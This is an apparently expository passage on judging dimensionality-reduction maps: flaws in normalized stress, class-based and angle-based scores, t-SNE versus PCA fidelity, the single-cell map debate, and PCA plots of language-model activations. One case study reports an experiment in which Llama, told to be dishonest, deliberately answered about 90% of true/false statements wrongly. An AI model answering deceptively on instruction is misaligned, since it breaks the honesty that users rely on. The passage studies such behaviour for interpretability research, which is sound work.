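Stress compares the distances themselves. With $\delta_{ij}$ for the distance in the data and $d_{ij}$ for the distance on the map, normalized stress is

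$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}^2}},$$

and lower values are better. The name suggests a score between 0 and 1, but there is no upper limit, and the value changes when someone merely enlarges the map, as Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, point out. Suppose the circle has radius 1. If we lay the eight points on the line 0.39 apart, the stress is 0.43. If we lay them 1 apart, it is 1.46, though the arrangement is the same. Putting all eight points on a single spot gives exactly 1, so by this score a useless map beats the larger of the two lines.

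The remedy is to compare each map at the size that minimizes its stress. Multiplying the map distances by $\alpha$ makes the squared stress a quadratic function of $\alpha$, with its minimum at $\alpha=\sum\delta_{ij}d_{ij}/\sum d_{ij}^2$. Smelser and colleagues call the stress at this size scale-normalized stress, though their printed formula for $\alpha$ mistakenly divides by the squared data distances.

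They tested the scores on 22 data sets, mapping each ten times with multidimensional scaling (which tries to preserve distances), t-SNE, and random positions in a square of side 1. A sensible distance score should rank the three in that order, from best to worst. Normalized stress did so in only 4.2% of cases, and in 83.3% it ranked the random map ahead of t-SNE. When they enlarged every map tenfold, normalized stress ranked the random map first in 79.2% of cases. The rank correlation produced the expected order in 91.7% of cases and scale-normalized stress in 90.8%, regardless of map size. Normalized stress probably failed because a map in a square of side 1 is tiny compared with most data, which keeps its stress near 1, whereas t-SNE usually draws much larger maps.

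This error affected published comparisons. Smelser and colleagues rescored the maps from Espadoto and colleagues' large survey of methods. Normalized stress had ranked t-SNE last of five methods on 12 of 17 data sets. When each map was resized to minimise its stress, t-SNE came second on 12 of the 17 and last on none. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) extends the criticism to the Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimises. t-SNE converts each distance $d$ in the map to an affinity using the Student curve $1/(1+d^2)$, which has a fixed unit of length, so enlarging a map changes its affinities and therefore the divergence.

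### Comparing classes

Many evaluations use class labels, such as the digit in each image. Neighbourhood hit is the share of a point's nearest neighbours on the map that have the same label. The silhouette score, defined earlier, is high if the classes form compact, separate clusters. Both scores depend only on the map and the labels, so a method can improve them by separating classes that overlap in the data.

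*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a data set with six classes that may form only three clusters: one class on its own, a mix of two, and a mix of the other three. A map that separated all six classes would get a better silhouette score than a map that showed three clusters, but the second map would be more accurate. *MAPLE* (2026) evaluates a new mapping method with 17 label-based scores. On handwritten digits, its neighbourhood hit is 0.922, against 0.911 for UMAP. The study acknowledges that classes need not be clusters, but says the classes in its chosen data sets are well defined. However, even well-defined classes, such as odd and even numbers, may not form clusters.

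*KG-Neighbor* (2026) notes that a point whose neighbours all belong to another class may be mislabelled or have more than one valid label. Such a point is therefore not necessarily an error in the map.

One improvement is to require separation on the map only where the data have it. Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity, which Jeon and colleagues introduced in 2023, compare how separate the classes are in the data with how separate they are on the map. They penalise a map that merges separate classes or separates overlapping ones. However, they rely on the classes' centres. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026) show in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* that this fails for five hollow spheres nested inside one another, where each sphere is a class. All five centres nearly coincide, so the measures treat the classes as completely overlapping and rank a random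 map best. The silhouette score instead favours a UMAP map with five separate blobs, which loses the nesting.

Their own score, the Class Angular Distortion Index (CADI), uses angles instead of centres. It takes a point $i$ in one class and two points $j$ and $l$ in another, and measures the angle $\theta$ at $i$ between the lines to $j$ and $l$, first in the data and then on the map. The index is the average squared difference of the cosines over $N$ such triples:

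$$\text{CADI}=\frac1N\sum_{\substack{i\in C_a\\ j,l\in C_b}}\big(\cos\theta_{\text{data}}(j,i,l)-\cos\theta_{\text{map}}(j,i,l)\big)^2 .$$

CADI is 0 if the map preserves every angle, and resizing or rotating the map does not change it. In the two Gaussian clouds with 10,000 variables described earlier, distances are about 141 within a cloud and 147 between clouds, so the angle at a point in one cloud between two points in the other is typically about 57 degrees. If a map draws the clouds as small islands far apart, that angle might shrink to 10 degrees. Such a triple contributes the squared difference between the cosines, $(0.54-0.98)^2$, or about 0.2. CADI therefore penalises exaggerated gaps, which the silhouette score rewards.

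Gunaratne and colleagues compared eight cluster scores on 5 synthetic and 14 real data sets. Only CADI ranked the random map last every time. Each of the other seven ranked it above a clearly more informative map at least once. In gene data from 357 liver samples, cancerous tissue varies much more than healthy tissue. t-SNE drew the two groups at equal size, but most of the scores still rated its map as good. CADI ranked the PCA map higher, and that map showed the difference in variation.

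CADI also has limits. It needs class labels, and its value is meaningless if the labels are unrelated to the data. Large classes influence it more than small ones. It does not always reflect whether classes are separate, so Gunaratne and colleagues still recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding groups. Maps from AngleEmbedding most often had the best CADI values, but Gunaratne and colleagues designed that method to minimise CADI.

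### Choosing a score that flatters

Most methods do well on the score closest to what they optimise. Multidimensional scaling, for example, minimises a form of stress and had the lowest scale-normalized stress on all 17 data sets that Smelser and colleagues rescored. A researcher who introduces a new method can therefore usually find a score on which it does best, without misreporting any results. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on the reliability of dimensionality-reduction maps and found far more work on new methods than on evaluating or interpreting existing ones.

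Tuning creates a similar problem, because good values on the scores that guided it are no longer independent evidence that the map is accurate. In *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent*, Susam and Mu (2026) have a language model adjust the settings of t-SNE or UMAP, guided by several scores and by the plot itself. They object that clustering scores penalise data that form a gradient or a continuous path, and that a low trustworthiness score does not show where on the map the distortion lies. Colouring each point by its own error can show the location, as a later section describes.

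Most scores also leave out the empty regions of the plot, although readers interpret a wide gap as a large difference. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) proposes a Gap Index to measure distortion in these regions.

### Is t-SNE local and PCA global?

In *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, Han (2026) used twelve data sets of 50,000 to 1.38 million points to test the textbook advice that t-SNE preserves local structure and PCA preserves global structure. The local score, $L$, is $R_{NX}$ at $k=10$. The global score, $G$, is the average of $R_{NX}$ over neighbourhood sizes from 30% to 50% of all points.

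Counting shared neighbours can measure global structure when each neighbourhood contains half the data. The overlap is then the share $h$ of all pairs in which one point is in the same half, nearer or farther, relative to the other in both the data and the map, and $R_{NX}$ equals $2h-1$. On a sample of 1,999 handwritten digits, $R_{NX}$ was 0.328 for PCA and 0.183 for t-SNE, so $h$ was 66% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

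Across 84 maps, the ranking by $G$ correlated at 0.84 with the ranking by the rank correlation of distances. $R_{NX}$ is usually summarised by the area under its curve with $k$ on a logarithmic scale, and the ranking by that area correlated at only 0.22 with the same distance-based ranking. The area gives small neighbourhoods most of the weight, so it is a poor guide to global structure, although it looks like an overall grade.

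Han's reversal test checks whether one map is better locally and another globally. It computes $L$ and $G$ for every point on both maps and averages the differences. Nearby points have similar errors because they share neighbours, so treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty. The test therefore divides the data into 20 blocks, leaves out one block at a time, and estimates the uncertainty from how much the averages change. The result counts as a reversal only if one map is significantly better on $L$ and the other on $G$.

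In the table, a result is firm if it holds with 10, 20 and 50 blocks, and narrow if it depends on the number of blocks. PCA's $L$ is at most 0.036 on every data set.

| Data | $L$, t-SNE | $G$, t-SNE | $G$, PCA | "t-SNE local, PCA global" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.326 | 0.471 | 0.743 | firm |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 0.300 | 0.544 | 0.668 | firm |
| Pathology-100K (tissue images) | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.597 | firm |
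| AG News (news texts) | 0.341 | 0.329 | 0.414 | firm |
| Covertype (land cover) | 0.624 | 0.197 | 0.302 | firm |
| MS MARCO (text passages) | 0.253 | 0.222 | 0.283 | firm |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.377 | 0.187 | 0.301 | narrow |
| Renal-Cortex (kidney cells) | 0.315 | 0.327 | 0.385 | narrow |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.199 | 0.297 | 0.327 | narrow |
| SEA-AD (brain cells) | 0.082 | 0.243 | 0.286 | within chance |
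| Brain-Cortex (brain cells) | 0.334 | 0.317 | 0.328 | within chance |
| Instacart (grocery purchases) | 0.102 | 0.236 | 0.213 | reversed |

The local half of the claim held on all twelve data sets, but the global half had exceptions. On Instacart, t-SNE was better at preserving both local and global structure. Of the seven methods tested, PCA had the highest $G$ on six data sets, and PaCMAP, a newer method that aims to preserve both kinds of structure, had the highest on four. UMAP had a higher $G$ than t-SNE on only four data sets, although many people consider it better at preserving global structure.

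A map described as preserving "local" or "global" structure does so better than other maps, but its score can still be low. On the 1.38 million brain cells, t-SNE kept about 8% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA kept almost none.

The largest text example consists of one million MS MARCO passages, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, as an AI agent might store them in its memory. t-SNE scored higher on $L$ by 0.213 and PCA scored higher on $G$ by 0.062, a statistically significant reversal ($p=2.6\times10^{-5}$). The two $R_{NX}$ curves crossed at neighbourhoods of 15% of the data, or about 150,000 passages (95% interval 79,100 to 221,700). Han recommends the t-SNE map for questions about fewer passages than that, such as what lies near a query, and the PCA map for questions about more passages, such as which topics are far apart.

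The advice is reasonable, but the low $p$-value is evidence that the difference exists, not that it is large. If we treat $G$ as a score at half the data, PCA correctly sorts about 64% of pairs into near and far, and t-SNE about 61%. The test also used a sample of 5,000 passages, in which a point's ten nearest neighbours correspond to roughly its 2,000 nearest among the full million. When the ten nearest were computed on all passages, the difference in $L$ was 0.253.

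Several choices affect the verdicts. Han started t-SNE from a PCA map. When he refitted it on the handwritten digits from five random starts, four of the six maps met the test's criterion for a reversal and the other two narrowly missed it, with $p$-values of 0.051 and 0.061. The PCA map can be unstable too. In 10 of 40 random subsets of 5,000 digits, its second axis turned by more than 60 degrees, and the average $G$ was 0.162 instead of 0.303. Raising t-SNE's perplexity from 30 to 500 on 60,000 digits made the map more global, increasing $G$ from 0.218 to 0.269, still below PCA's 0.318, but it also halved $L$ from 0.370 to 0.180.

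The definition of distance matters even more. For the real data, Han used straight-line distances or angles between the points. On the Swiss roll, he instead measured distance along the rolled-up sheet, and t-SNE scored a $G$ of 0.84 and PCA 0.24. Whether PCA counts as a global method therefore depends partly on which distances the analyst wants to preserve.

Han also developed some of the methods he tested. His refinement of t-SNE, SR-tSNE2, had the highest $L$ on all twelve data sets, but it explicitly optimises the order of each point's ten nearest neighbours, the same number that $L$ counts. This does not affect the comparison between ordinary t-SNE and PCA.

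Neither score covers groups of intermediate size, such as the cells of one type. For these, Han calculated $R_{NX}$ separately for each point, with $k$ set by the size of its group. Across the 24 cell types in the SEA-AD data, this score had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the share of a type's cells that a search on the map would miss, compared with −0.37 for $L$. A map can therefore have a good average score even if a search on it would miss many cells in particular groups.

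### The dispute over single-cell maps

Much of the debate over these maps has been among biologists. Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, and researchers routinely reduce the results to a few dozen principal components, then plot them with t-SNE or UMAP. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that such plots do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

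They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the gene data, using the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of cells in the two lists combined that appear in only one. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which means that fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours survived on average. This measure makes the loss look larger than neighbour overlap does, since a cell that keeps half its neighbours has an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard distance of 0.67. Much of the loss occurred before plotting, when the data were reduced to 50 principal components. Han's scores for cell data do not include this earlier loss, because they use the 50 components as the reference.

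The maps also distorted larger structures. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps correlated with those in the gene data at 0.4 or less. They also found small groups of cells that were all the same distance from one another. That distance was small in some groups and large in others, but the two kinds of group looked the same on a UMAP map.

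In one case, the distortion would have changed a practical conclusion about MNN and Scanorama, two programs for merging data from different experiments. Both mixed the cells to a similar degree in the gene data, but on the UMAP maps MNN appeared to mix them well and Scanorama hardly at all.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They write that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a standard formula for how many dimensions are enough for any set of $n$ points, so a particular data set may need far fewer.

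In the best-known part of the study, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant, while preserving distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP do. One score correlates the distances between cell types in the data with those on the map, and a second does the same for the spread within each type. On three data sets, PCA scored best, and the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP or better. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary.

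Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results and rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve, and neither registers whether cell types overlap on the map. Lause and colleagues added four scores:

| Score | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting a cell's type from its neighbours on the map | above 90% | below 62% |
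| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 15% to 40% | below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types | higher by more than 0.3 | lower |
| Agreement between cell types and clusters found on the map (adjusted mutual information) | higher by more than 0.25 | lower |

The first two rows are consistent if most false neighbours are cells of the same type that are also nearby in the data. In that case, the map reliably shows the type of a cell's neighbours but not which cells they are.

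Three of the four scores use labels that the original studies created by clustering, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. The fourth score, neighbour overlap, uses no labels. It is enough to refute the claim that t-SNE and UMAP maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped map, but it does not show that distances on them are reliable.

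Lause and colleagues are less convincing about the silhouette scores, which were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data. They suggest that distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide and perhaps not worth preserving. That may be true, but there is another possible explanation for the higher scores. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw the same strong clusters from data with very different silhouette scores, so a higher score on the map does not show that t-SNE has uncovered tighter groups.

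The two sides also report different results for predicting a cell's type. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from a two-dimensional map were consistently worse than those from higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP did as well as the gene data or better. The tests do not settle the question because they used different numbers of neighbours (50 against 10) and mostly different data.

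Both studies found that most nearest neighbours change and that distances are badly distorted, and both advise against using map coordinates in further calculations. They disagree about whether such a map is still useful for forming hypotheses. Lause and colleagues think it is, as long as the researcher then tests each hypothesis on the original data. Chari and Pachter reply, in effect, that researchers cannot tell which features are worth testing, and may adjust the settings until the map matches their expectations.

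In their review, de Bodt and colleagues favour cautious use of these maps. The review grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in March 2024, and its authors include Kobak and UMAP's co-inventor McInnes, so it mainly reflects the views of people who develop these methods. They compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes, and give examples from their own work in which a map led to a discovery, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Maps have also exposed duplicated samples and incorrect labels, which researchers can confirm without the map.

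They also report that some critics have likened the maps to reading tea leaves and want researchers to stop using them. They think the maps attract more criticism than clustering algorithms do, although clustering also involves subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more, since it reduces every point to a group name. They attribute the difference to the immediacy of pictures, which makes a map useful but also makes a false impression hard to correct.

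## Case studies: plots of language-model activations

Researchers have mapped the internal states of language-processing networks since at least 1991, when Elman used PCA to follow a small network as it read sentences word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that mentions this work, urges caution about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Quality scores do not help with that question because they measure how well a map matches the activations, not how the model uses them. Researchers have therefore also checked their plots by training classifiers on the full activations, repeating a plot with meaningless data, or altering the activations to see whether the model's answers change.

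### A component that measured vector length

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a model's activations distinguish coherent statements from contradictions and paradoxes. Lee used 17 philosophical puzzles, such as the barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. Each puzzle had a standard wording, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same topic, for 85 statements in total. Lee asked the model, Gemma 3 4B, to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Lee recorded the activation that passes from one block to the next, a list of 2,560 numbers, just before the model answered, and drew PCA maps for four layers.

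None of the maps separated the four labels. In the map of layer 12, a statement's position along the first component correlated almost perfectly (0.99995) with the length of its activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). This map had looked the most trustworthy because its two components explained 94.3% of the variance, and the first alone explained 92.2%.

This happens when activations all point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length. Each activation is then $h_i = r_i u + e_i$, where $u$ is the shared direction, $r_i$ is roughly the length and $e_i$ is the rest. If $r_i$ varies much more than $e_i$, the first component is $u$, and a point's position along it is $r_i$ minus the average. At layer 12, the first component had nearly 12 times as much variance as all the others combined. When Lee divided every vector by its length and repeated the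 PCA, the first component accounted for only 26.1% of the variance.

Gemma models normalise an activation before each block processes it, so the blocks do not receive its length, which dominates this map. Length still has an indirect effect, because adding a given vector changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

The activations did contain information about coherence. Lee trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, to tell coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept all five versions of each puzzle together in either the training or the test data, and scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two classes. Guessing would score 0.50.

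| Classifier's input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activation before the first block | 0.50 |
| Activation at layer 12 | 0.69 |
| Activation at layer 18 | 0.79 |
| Activation at the final layer | 0.76 |
| Number of tokens in the prompt | 0.54 |
| Words and word pairs in the statement | 0.49 |
| Short letter sequences in the statement | 0.52 |

Explained variance did not indicate how well the probe performed. The layer-18 map explained less variance than the layer-12 map (74.4%), although the probe did better at layer 18. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model labelled a statement coherent, reached 0.92 at layer 17, but this figure is uncertain because the model gave that label to only 12 of the 85 statements.

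The probe results also have a weakness: every coherent statement is a control, so a probe might detect something about how Lee wrote the controls. Classifiers that used only the text did poorly, which makes this less likely. The absence of four clusters in the plot may also reflect the activations accurately. The model called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the 24 plain contradictions, so its activations need not contain Lee's four groups.

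### True and false statements

PCA can also give a clean picture for one set of sentences but not another, even in the same model. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge statements as "True" or "False". The instructions told the models to be honest, to be dishonest, or neither.

One set consisted of 1,496 statements built on a single template, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." On the PCA maps of Llama's activations, true and false statements from this set began to separate around layer 8 of 32 and were almost completely separated by layer 14. Two other sets, one of 4,450 general claims and one of 31,960 factual statements on mixed subjects, had no common template, and their true and false statements overlapped at every layer.

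The template explains most of the difference. City sentences differ in little besides the city, the country and whether the two match, while general claims also differ in topic, vocabulary, grammar and length. Suppose truth contributes a variance of 4 along its own direction in both sets. If no other direction among the city sentences has a variance above 3, truth is the first component. If ten directions among the general claims have variances above 4, truth is the eleventh, and a map of two components omits it. A classifier could still find the truth direction equally well in both sets. This fits the earlier finding that the truth direction's share of the variance differs greatly between tasks.

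Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition may be present, but the overlap can occur without it. They also take the overlapping maps as a sign of "limited linear separability". This does not follow, because two groups that overlap on the first two components can be perfectly separable along a third.

The clean maps are also ambiguous. Under the honest instruction, the answer the model is about to give nearly always matches the truth of the statement. Under the dishonest instruction, it is mostly the opposite, because Llama followed the instruction and answered about 90% of the simple statements wrongly. In both cases, colouring the dots by truth or by answer produces the same two clusters, with the colours swapped under the dishonest instruction. A map for a single instruction therefore cannot show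 whether the activations represent the truth of the statement or the model's answer.

Long and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and their negations, then tested them on 14 new sets, including the two untemplated sets where PCA showed nothing. The other 12 joined templated statements with "and" or "or". At layer 16 of Llama, under the honest instruction, they report average accuracies of 77% for an ordinary linear probe and 83% for a variant that allows for negation. Because these are averages, the results on the two untemplated sets could still be poor.

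The second method was the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx W f(x) + b, \qquad \text{with most entries of } f(x) \text{ equal to } 0.$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, and $f(x)$ lists how strongly each one is active. On the general claims, the average $f(x)$ differed sharply between the dishonest and honest instructions, most of all at layer 16 of Llama. The honest and neutral instructions gave nearly the same averages, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

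The PCA maps compare true with false statements, while the autoencoder analysis compares instructions, averaged over true and false statements. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, although Long and colleagues present the autoencoder result as a success where PCA failed. A fair comparison would require a PCA map coloured by instruction. Some of the difference between instructions may also come from their wording, since only the dishonest prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

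### Concepts in low-variance directions

In both studies, a probe could find information that the first two components omitted. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) examined 17 language models and concluded that concepts generally lie in low-variance directions, and that PCA plots therefore risk missing them. Whether the second claim follows from the first depends on which vectors the variance refers to.

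It does not refer to activations. A language model has an unembedding vector $\gamma(w)$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and it scores a token as the next word by multiplying that vector with the final activation. Acharya and colleagues computed

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \frac{G^\top G}{N},$$

where the rows of $G$ are the unembedding vectors of the $N$ tokens that belong to one language, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. They did not subtract the mean, so $\Sigma$ is not strictly a covariance matrix either. Its eigenvectors depend only on the model's fixed vocabulary vectors, while a PCA map of activations uses the covariance of activations on particular texts.

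They then found a direction for each of 27 concepts, such as male versus female or verb versus past tense, by averaging the difference between the final-layer activations of paired words. To measure where each direction lies, they added eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue until these covered half of the direction's squared length. On average, these eigenvectors accounted for 92.6% of the total variance, compared with 75.8% for a random direction.

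The gap is clear in 14 of the 17 models, close to zero in two Llama models and reversed in OLMoE. Acharya and colleagues report a second measure that is negative in all 17 models, but it is also negative for random directions, which weakens a supporting test that used linear probes to find the concept directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions score −0.185 on this measure and random directions score −0.175.

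The link to PCA is therefore unproven, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance of activations may have a different structure. They also computed the same kind of word-pair difference from the unembedding vectors, which $\Sigma$ does describe, and found the opposite result. In four models, the concepts lay in directions of higher variance than random pairs of words did, so a PCA map of unembedding vectors might show these concepts relatively well. Quemy's and Salfati's experiments on GPT-2, described earlier, are better evidence about activations because they measured the variance of activations directly.

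### Circles of days and months

The best-known shapes in language-model activations are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around circles in GPT-2's activations.

To make these plots, they grouped directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that point in similar ways, which produced 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's directions, then applied PCA to the result rather than to whole activations. The circles of days and months appear on the second and third components. The first is an "intensity" direction, so the whole shape resembles a cone. As in Lee's study, the first component captured a difference in strength, so a standard map of the first two components would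 not have shown the circle face on.

With 1,000 clusters and several pairs of components to choose from, a striking shape could turn up by chance. Engels and colleagues therefore also scored every cluster on whether its cloud of points could be split into simpler parts. One score is the lowest mutual information between the cloud's two coordinates across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band. The three circular clusters rank 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two scores. They stand out, but many clusters without an obvious meaning score about as well.

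A circle is also easy to produce. Suppose the similarity of two days' activations depends only on how many days apart they are around the week, and falls with that distance. The covariance matrix then has waves as eigenvectors, as with the shifted signals described earlier. The slowest cosine and sine waves have equal eigenvalues and come first, so day $j$ lands at

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\;\sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\Big).$$

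This derivation does not require a model that can calculate with days. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites earlier work that traces circles of months to how often words occur near each other in text.

GPT-2 illustrates that a model can have a circle in its activations without using it. It correctly answered 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers.

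Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, could do the task. Mistral answered 31 day questions and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. Their activations for the starting day or month also form circles, which appear on the first two components in many layers. Engels and colleagues intervened in three steps to find out whether the models use these circles.

1. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the ideal circle, with each day at its proper angle.
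2. They moved the activation for, say, Monday to the position of another day on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts.
3. They let the model continue and compared its scores for the original answer and for the answer that fits the new day.

In the early layers, changing only the activation's position on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about a different day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, and the effect was clearest for days of the week. At positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the angle.

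This is good evidence that Mistral and Llama use the circle, though not at every layer where it appears. In the day task, Mistral copies the day to the end of the prompt around layers 15 to 17, and from there on the intervention has much less effect. Yet one of the clearest circles in the study comes from layer 30, long after the model has stopped relying on it at that position.

### Polytopes of categories

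In another case, critics reproduced the published shapes with nonsense. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which are fixed weights and not activations. They first whitened the vectors:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb E[\gamma]\big).$$

Afterwards every direction has variance 1. They then estimated one vector $\ell_w$ for each concept $w$ from the words that belong to it. The concepts and their words come from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of categories.

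Their theory predicts that the step from a general concept to a special case is at right angles to the general concept, for example $\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})$. Otherwise, making the model more likely to mention an animal would also change which kind of animal it mentions. The theory also predicts that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The plots of Gemma's vectors showed both patterns.

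Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025 blog track) that the same pictures appear where they should not. When they ran the original code on emotions, joy appeared at right angles to sadness instead of opposite to it. The right angles and polytopes also appeared when they made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and when they replaced Gemma's vectors with random ones.

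The objection is decisive for the polytopes, because any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. A plot of four category vectors in the space they span therefore has to show one. The useful information is how closely the words gather around the corners. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post, made the same criticism, and one of its readers repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The polytopes appeared again, but the random sets lay closer to the centre than the animals did.

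The right angles are more complicated. Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening makes word vectors as nearly orthogonal as possible, and that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost orthogonal anyway, with cosines of typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. But two concept vectors at right angles to each other are not what Park and colleagues predict. Suppose all word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and each concept vector is the average over its words. Let the general concept $P$ have $n$ words, and let the special concept $C$ consist of some of them. Then

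$$\ell_P\cdot\ell_C=\frac1n=\lVert\ell_P\rVert^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_P\cdot(\ell_C-\ell_P)=0.$$

The right angle is exact whatever the words mean, because it only requires that every word of $C$ is also in $P$. (This relation fails for sums, which Golechha and colleagues use instead of averages in their printed example.) If $C$ and $P$ share no words, $\ell_P\cdot\ell_C$ is 0 and the angle is no longer a right angle. With 100 words in $P$ and 20 in $C$, the cosine between $\ell_P$ and $\ell_C-\ell_P$ is then −0.41.

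One of the original researchers replied under the earlier post with new controls that match this calculation. The right angles remained when the researcher shuffled the vectors among the words but kept the categories, and disappeared when each concept was paired with a random general one. When the general and specific concepts were estimated from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, so they do depend on meaning in the real model. The objection also does not undermine a control in the original study, in which concept vectors estimated from some of a category's words correctly picked out its other words, but not after shuffling.

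The reply also corrects the critics' plot of joy and sadness, which had misled readers in much the same way as the plots they criticised. The vectors for sadness and for all emotions spanned the plot's plane, so it contained no estimate of the vector for joy. The cosine between the estimated vectors for joy and sadness is 0.22, so they are neither opposite nor quite at right angles.

Even a real geometric pattern may be little evidence of how a model works. Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. They prove that if this co-occurrence similarity is positive and falls with distance in the hierarchy, the leading components separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a hierarchy with plants (flower, tree) and animals (bird, fish), the second component separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth make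 the finer divisions. At the rate of decline they measured, the broad division's eigenvalue is about 1.5 times that of each finer one.

This pattern appears both in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors and in word2vec, a much simpler method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence. The hierarchy in Gemma is therefore real, but it may be a by-product of word statistics rather than the result of a special mechanism for handling categories.

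A study by Acharya and colleagues adds some doubt about the whitening. They tested whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another, and compared it with a control that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Real whitening beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of cases, and the control did so in 51.0%, so neither helped.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

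*Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a general argument from such cases. It distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns that describe the activations well, from features of the model, which are the quantities the model's computations use. PCA and sparse autoencoders are fitted only to the activations of one layer, so they find features of the activations, which may not match the features of the model.

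- A model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. A plot of its activations shows the curve, although no computation depends on it.
- A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers might read colour and shape separately, or might treat the four combinations as units. The activations can be the same in both cases.
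- Ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses a single weighted sum of their outputs. Only one of the ten dimensions matters, and PCA has no reason to pick it.

A reader who tried the last example found two dominant components. If each neuron outputs a multiple of $x$ when that multiple is positive and 0 otherwise, the ten outputs are proportional to one fixed list of numbers for positive $x$ and to another for negative $x$. The two components spanned these two lists. The relevant direction appeared in a PCA of the gradients, which measure how the result changes with each neuron's output, because all the gradients are multiples of the next layer's weights. This remedy supports the essay's main point, since gradients describe the model's computation and not its activations.

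Other readers thought the title too strong. One said that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Another argued that a description in terms of "red square" and "red circle" is useful even if the model handles colour and shape separately, as long as people can understand it. The essayists replied that the same defence would justify looking at raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but are hard to understand. They agreed that their own argument is not conclusive.

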